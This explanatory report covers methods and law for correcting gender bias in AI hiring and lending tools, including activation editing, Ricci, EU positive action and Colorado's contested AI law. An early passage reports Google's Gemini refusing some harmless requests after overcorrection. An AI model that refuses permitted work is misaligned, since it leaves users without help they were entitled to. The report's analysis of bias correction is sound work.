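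The best-known overcorrection came in February 2024, when users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it drew women as popes and people of various races as German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped it from drawing people that month. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests.

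Google began letting users generate pictures of people again in August 2024, starting with paying customers and using a newer image model, Imagen 3. It said it had improved its test sets and had people try to make the feature fail. It also blocked photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and pictures of children.

The original correction made sense for a request such as "a surgeon", which leaves the gender open, but was wrong for "a medieval pope". The faulty version would have scored well on a bias test consisting only of occupations, so a test of a correction also needs to include requests that the correction should not affect.

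### Editing a model's internal representations

The most ambitious remedy is to find where a model represents gender and change that representation. Researchers first tried this on word embeddings. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a direction in the embeddings that ran from words like "he" to words like "she", and removed it from words that should be neutral, so that "nurse", for example, was no closer to "she" than to "he".

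Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that deleting the gender direction from word embeddings hid much of the bias without removing it. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards men and the 500 that had leaned most towards women, and had a program sort the edited embeddings into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original leaning in 92.5% of cases. "Nurse" had moved away from "she", but it was still close to other words that had been near "she". The edited embeddings passed the usual test because it measured only the deleted direction.

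Karvonen and Marks used a related method on four open language models. As a model reads a text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about women and for texts about men, and took the difference between the averages as the gender direction, after some rescaling. They then changed every activation as the model read a résumé:

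new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

Suppose texts about women average 3 along this direction and texts about men average −1. The midpoint is 1, so the edit moves every text to 1 and leaves everything else unchanged. The researchers chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. They did the same for race.

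The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. The researchers had found the directions using short invented scenarios, but the correction also worked on real résumés. It also reduced the racial gaps that appeared when a résumé without a name mentioned a historically Black college. The experiment didn't include the obvious equivalent for gender, a women's college.

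| Model | Score on a general knowledge test, before and after | Share of candidates interviewed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's increase of 13.5 points. If a model favours one of two equally large groups by 12 points, raising the other group to the same level increases the average by only 6 points. Even with gaps of that size for both race and gender, the increase would be 12 points. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone. Mistral Small 24B offered fewer interviews after the edit, so some candidates lost an interview when the gap closed.

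Gonen and Goldberg's objection applies only partly here, because Karvonen and Marks tested the models' decisions and not just the direction they edited. They didn't try to remove every association with gender, and a model that hires evenly after the edit might still write stereotyped stories. An employer can't make this edit to a commercial model like Claude or GPT, since only the vendor has access to the activations. The models Karvonen and Marks edited date from 2024 and early 2025, so a vendor would have to test the method again on a current one.

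### When does a correction cost accuracy?

Correcting a bias need not cost anything when the bias was a mistake. A lender that refuses women who would have repaid loses money, so it gains by identifying them. An employer likewise gains by correcting a hiring tool that overlooks good applicants because they write "collaborated" where men write "executed".

Removing a gender gap makes a system less accurate when the gap reflects a real difference in what the system predicts. Young men do have more car accidents, so an insurer that must ignore this will predict claims less accurately. The rule may still be justified, because society may prefer that careful young men not pay for careless ones, but someone has to bear the cost of the less accurate predictions.

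Some of the accuracy that a tool appears to lose when its bias is corrected is not a real loss. If managers' ratings are biased against women, a corrected tool will seem less accurate when an auditor checks it against those ratings, even though it has improved.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) is more optimistic. It compares several general-purpose LLMs with a model built for hiring, and concludes that a well-designed model can be both fairer and more accurate. That is a good reason to look for a better model before accepting a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. But it doesn't show that the best available model could be made fairer without losing accuracy, because it compares different models, not one model before and after a correction.

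### What "removed" can mean

A correction that works for one task may not work for another. In Gerszberg and colleagues' study, models hired women more often than men but mostly offered them lower pay. A vendor that adjusted such a model to favour men more in every task would narrow the hiring gap but widen the pay gap.

A vendor's claim to have removed gender bias can therefore only mean that the bias is below a stated tolerance, on stated tests, for a stated version of the system. For example, a vendor might make a claim that someone can check, such as that in version 4.1, using the employer's own prompt, women's and men's interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points across 5,000 pairs of matched résumés. If 7% of the pairs received different answers, as with GPT-5.4-mini, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points, so a measured gap of up to 1.3 points would support the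 claim.

The vendor should also publish the interview rates before and after the correction, because a tool can close the gap by rejecting more people. The vendor should repeat the test when the employer changes the prompt, since a page of text about company culture can undo a correction.

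## Can the law require correction for gender without requiring discrimination?

An employer that lowers the pass mark for women to close a gap in pass rates risks a disparate treatment claim from the men it rejects. If it leaves the gap alone, it risks a disparate impact claim from women. Whether a law can avoid this dilemma depends mostly on the kind of correction it requires.

### Why American employers can't adjust scores

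The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of sex, race, colour, religion or national origin. Congress was responding to public employment agencies that had ranked applicants' aptitude scores only against those of people of the same race. If a hiring tool's score counts as a test result, which seems likely, an employer cannot set a cut-off of 66 for women and 70 for men.

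The same act added disparate impact to Title VII, the main federal ban on job discrimination. An applicant must first show that a particular practice disadvantages women. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would meet its needs with less impact. The act therefore requires employers to justify practices that produce gaps, but also forbids the most direct way of closing those gaps.

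The law makes a narrow exception for physical differences. The FBI required 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female ones, and Jay Bauer, who managed 29, sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that different standards can be lawful if they demand the same level of fitness from each sex. This exception probably wouldn't help the vendor of a tool that scores accountants, because accounting doesn't depend on physical fitness.

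The leading case on the conflict, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), concerned race, but the ban at issue also covers sex. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5 to 4.

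The Court held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A large racial gap in results isn't enough, because the employer would lose only if the exam was not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. New Haven had little evidence beyond the gap.

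### Choosing a different model before use

The Court also said in *Ricci* that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. This gives AI developers a lot of latitude, since they often train many versions of a model before picking one. Suppose a developer has two versions of the hiring tool from the earlier example, in which 300 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men are qualified. Neither version uses gender as an input.

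| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Qualified women selected | Qualified men selected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 310 | 450 | 0.69 | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| Version B | 350 | 430 | 0.81 | 90% | 76% | 86% |

The versions are equally accurate overall, so a rejected woman could argue that the employer should have adopted B as the alternative. The developer can probably choose B lawfully if it does so before anyone applies, because everyone then faces the same model and cut-off, and no man has lost a result he had already earned. If the employer runs A, dislikes the list and switches to B, it is in much the same position as New Haven.

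Version B misses 24% of the qualified men, compared with 10% of the qualified women, and a man it rejects could argue that the developer chose version B because of sex. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that courts can't demand extra evidence from claimants because they belong to a majority group. His case would still be weak, since he had no right to version A. But the Supreme Court has not decided whether its remark about designing tests applies to a developer that compares finished models by their effect on women and men.

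Other corrections carry less risk. An employer could allow everyone a career gap of three years instead of one, which would help some men too. A developer could collect better data on women, or remove the influence of names, as Karvonen and Marks did by editing models' activations. This edit uses gender to find the problem, but the edited model treats women and men with the same résumé more alike. That reduces disparate treatment, so it's odd to call it discrimination.

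### Positive action in Europe

European law leaves more room to favour women deliberately. The EU's founding treaties let member states keep or adopt "specific advantages" for the under-represented sex at work. Lawyers call this positive action, and the EU's Court of Justice has set its limits in a series of cases about public employers.

In *Kalanke* (1995), the court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man wherever women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule from another German state because that rule allowed the man to be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a professorship to a less qualified woman. The court has been more permissive about earlier stages of hiring, and in *Badeck* (2000) it accepted a rule that guaranteed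 interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented.

An employer that added four points to every woman's score would therefore risk breaking European law as well, because some women would overtake better-qualified men. Breaking ties in favour of women is closer to what the court allows, but a program that did this every time would resemble the rule in *Kalanke*, so someone would have to consider the man individually. A language model that favours candidates with women's names, as many did in Rozado's hiring tests, doesn't qualify as positive action, since nobody adopted the preference as a policy or checked whether women were under-represented in the job.

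Positive action can even be compulsory in the EU. Under a 2022 directive, large listed companies with too few women or men on their boards must prefer an equally qualified candidate of the under-represented sex, with exceptions for individual circumstances. But since the *Test-Achats* ruling, insurers in the EU can't use gender to set a customer's price.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado tried to make companies prevent discrimination before anyone sued. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024 despite voicing reservations about its effect on innovation, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The law covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and school places.

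Colorado's law required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) quotes the definition, "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of sex, race or another protected characteristic. Deployers would also have had to adopt a risk management policy and assess each system's impact every year, but the law set no metric or threshold.

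It made an exception for systems used to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". For example, an employer could have used AI to find more women to invite to apply for engineering jobs without breaching the duty.

The duty was due to start on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers couldn't agree on amendments, so they postponed it to 30 June.

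### xAI and the Justice Department sue

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. It argued that the law would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing the company to change Grok's outputs to suit the state's views on fairness. It also said that the law was too vague, that it regulated business outside Colorado, and that the diversity exception violated the Equal Protection Clause, which requires states to treat people equally.

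The free-speech argument applies better to a chatbot than to the systems the law covered. If an employer uses Grok to rank applicants, Colorado's interest is in who gets the job, and states have regulated hiring decisions for decades. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because a developer looking at versions A and B could not have told from the law whether reasonable care required B.

The federal government joined the case on 24 April, relying only on equal protection. The Justice Department (2026) objected that the law required AI companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while excusing discrimination meant to advance diversity. The first objection is more far-reaching. The government's complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, says that companies would adjust their systems to remove disparities until "demographic calibration becomes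 the standard for compliance". Where places are limited, as in hiring, giving more to one group leaves fewer for another, so on this view the state was compelling companies to discriminate.

If a court accepted that argument, it would threaten much more than one state's AI law, because every disparate-impact law gives companies some reason to monitor outcomes by group. But a judge could find the same duty unconstitutional for race and acceptable for gender, because the Supreme Court applies a somewhat less strict test to sex than to race, which governments may use to classify people only in the rarest cases.

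### The halt and the replacement

No court has ruled on any of these claims. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge halted enforcement because the parties had jointly asked for it. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* has a heading that correctly refers to a federal court blocking enforcement, but the judge didn't consider whether the law was constitutional.

Colorado then replaced the law. Lawmakers introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the new act removes the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that it also omits the diversity exception.

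| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Assessment by the deployer | Every year | None |
| Exception for diversity | Yes | No |
| Notice that a system is in use | Yes | Yes |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal to a person | Simpler explanation, correction of data, review by a person |
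| Start date | 30 June 2026, after one delay | 1 January 2027 |

Under the new act, a company must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must give them a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). People can then correct false data and ask for a person to reconsider. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, note that companies must provide this human review only as far as is commercially reasonable, and put the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

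Discrimination by AI remains unlawful in Colorado under the state's older laws. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* explains that courts will divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, and neither can use a contract to pass on responsibility for its own discrimination.

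These rights will help a woman who suspects a tool misjudged her, since she will at least know it exists, which many applicants in New York don't. But she will learn only about her own case. If the tool rejected 30% of women and 10% of men, she won't learn that from the notice, and the company no longer has to find out.

The new act may also take effect without anyone to enforce it. The April order covers any replacement passed in the same session, and stops the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban on enforcement. xAI has 28 days to make that request after Colorado adopts its final rules. The rules were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October, when Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making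 Technology Act*, asked for at least another year to comply. The court docket, last updated on 16 November, shows no request from xAI.

EPIC, a privacy campaign group, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement law may make some or all of the company's claims moot. In that case, the Justice Department's theory would remain untested, although it had already helped persuade a state to drop its law.

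### Washington retreats from disparate impact

The Colorado case is part of a wider federal campaign. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. According to the order, such liability all but forces businesses to balance their numbers by race. The order also asks the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this liability. However, an executive order can't repeal Title VII.

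The clearest change so far is in credit, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule ending disparate-impact liability took effect on 21 July 2026. Mayer Brown's *CFPB Sued Over Fair Lending Rule Under Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) lists two other changes: a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying, and strict limits on special lending programmes run for profit, including those for women. A bank that finds a gap in its loans to women therefore has fewer ways to close it openly.

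Two lawsuits challenge the rule, and neither appears to have produced a ruling. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), filed in Washington on 27 May, argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of practice by Congress, regulators and courts. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs also include two private companies, one that does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and one that develops software. Both companies may lose business if lenders test less. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October.

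The outcome will probably depend on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex and doesn't mention effects, which helps the Bureau. The plaintiffs can answer that Congress knew about disparate impact when it extended the act in 1976, and that regulators have accepted it ever since. Mortgages are a partial exception whoever wins, because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the housing act allows disparate-impact claims.

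Several states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey's detailed disparate-impact rules, adopted in December 2025, cover employment, housing and lending and apply to automated tools. Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment also covers discriminatory effects. A company that operates nationally may therefore still have to test for gaps in outcomes, whatever federal agencies do.

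### Would companies turn to quotas?

Critics of disparate impact have a good point about incentives. A lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, and the safest way to avoid one is to have no gap. The perfect hiring tool from the earlier example selects 300 women and 500 men, a ratio of 0.60. To reach 0.80, the developer would have to select 100 unqualified women or reject 125 qualified men. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump warned that Colorado's law might force models to produce false results, and a strict numerical rule would do so in this case.

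Disparate-impact law, however, doesn't require the developer to reach 0.80, because a perfectly accurate tool has a strong justification. The Supreme Court addressed the danger of quotas in its 2015 housing decision by holding that a gap alone is not enough and that the claimant must identify the policy that caused it.

Colorado's 2024 law had a similar limit, since its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. So the Justice Department's claim that the law imposed liability for statistical gaps alone looks overstated. The government's better argument is that companies had to act before a court had found a gap unlawful, and a company worried about liability would correct lawful gaps too.

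How nervous a vendor is about a low ratio will depend on how hard it is to defend. A small vendor whose product has a ratio of 0.75 might need to study how hundreds of hires performed to prove that its scores predict good work, while adjusting the model until the ratio reaches 0.80 might take an afternoon. Some vendors will adjust the model, and a regulator who looks only at the ratio will see an improvement. Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by accepting a documented search for better models as evidence of reasonable care, and by banning separate cut-offs for men and women outright, as the Civil Rights Act of 1991 does for employment tests.

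### What would a ban on intent miss?

A law against intentional discrimination can reach some uses of software, although supporters of disparate impact reply that it can't because software has no intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles public utility that charged women more for their pensions because women live longer on average. The utility had no hostility to women and its statistics were correct, but it had used sex to set the price. By the same reasoning, a lender whose model takes gender as an input could be liable for disparate treatment even if its motives were innocent. An employer whose model scores Emily below James on the same résumé might also be liable, although the employer could say that it never chose to use gender.

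The reply is right about proxies. Amazon's engineers didn't decide to reward "executed" because men wrote it more often. And a company doesn't necessarily form an unlawful intent when it learns what its model is doing. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that gave veterans priority for government jobs, though over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Court held that discriminatory intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on women, and that the legislature had chosen this one in spite of that effect.

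Under a rule that prohibits only intentional discrimination, an employer could find that its career-gap filter rejects three times as many women as men, and that the gaps don't predict performance, and still face little legal risk if it kept the filter because replacing it was inconvenient. A competitor that tried to help the same women by lowering their cut-off would be breaking the law. The rule therefore gives companies little reason to test their systems and makes it risky to act on the results.

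Under disparate impact law, the first employer has to justify the filter, and it can't. It can drop the filter for everyone without considering any applicant's gender. The law can most easily demand a correction in cases like this, because the filter was rejecting people for no good reason. Cases are harder when the filter does predict performance but still disadvantages women, because the justification defence usually lets the employer keep it.

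California is about to try a softer incentive. From 1 January 2027, its privacy rules will require many businesses that leave important decisions to software to let people opt out or appeal to a person. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes an exception for hiring tools that assess only the ability to do the job and that work "without unlawfully discriminating". The exception gives employers a reason to test their tools. If the results are bad, an employer can switch to a better model or let rejected applicants appeal to a person, and neither option requires it to add points to anyone's score.
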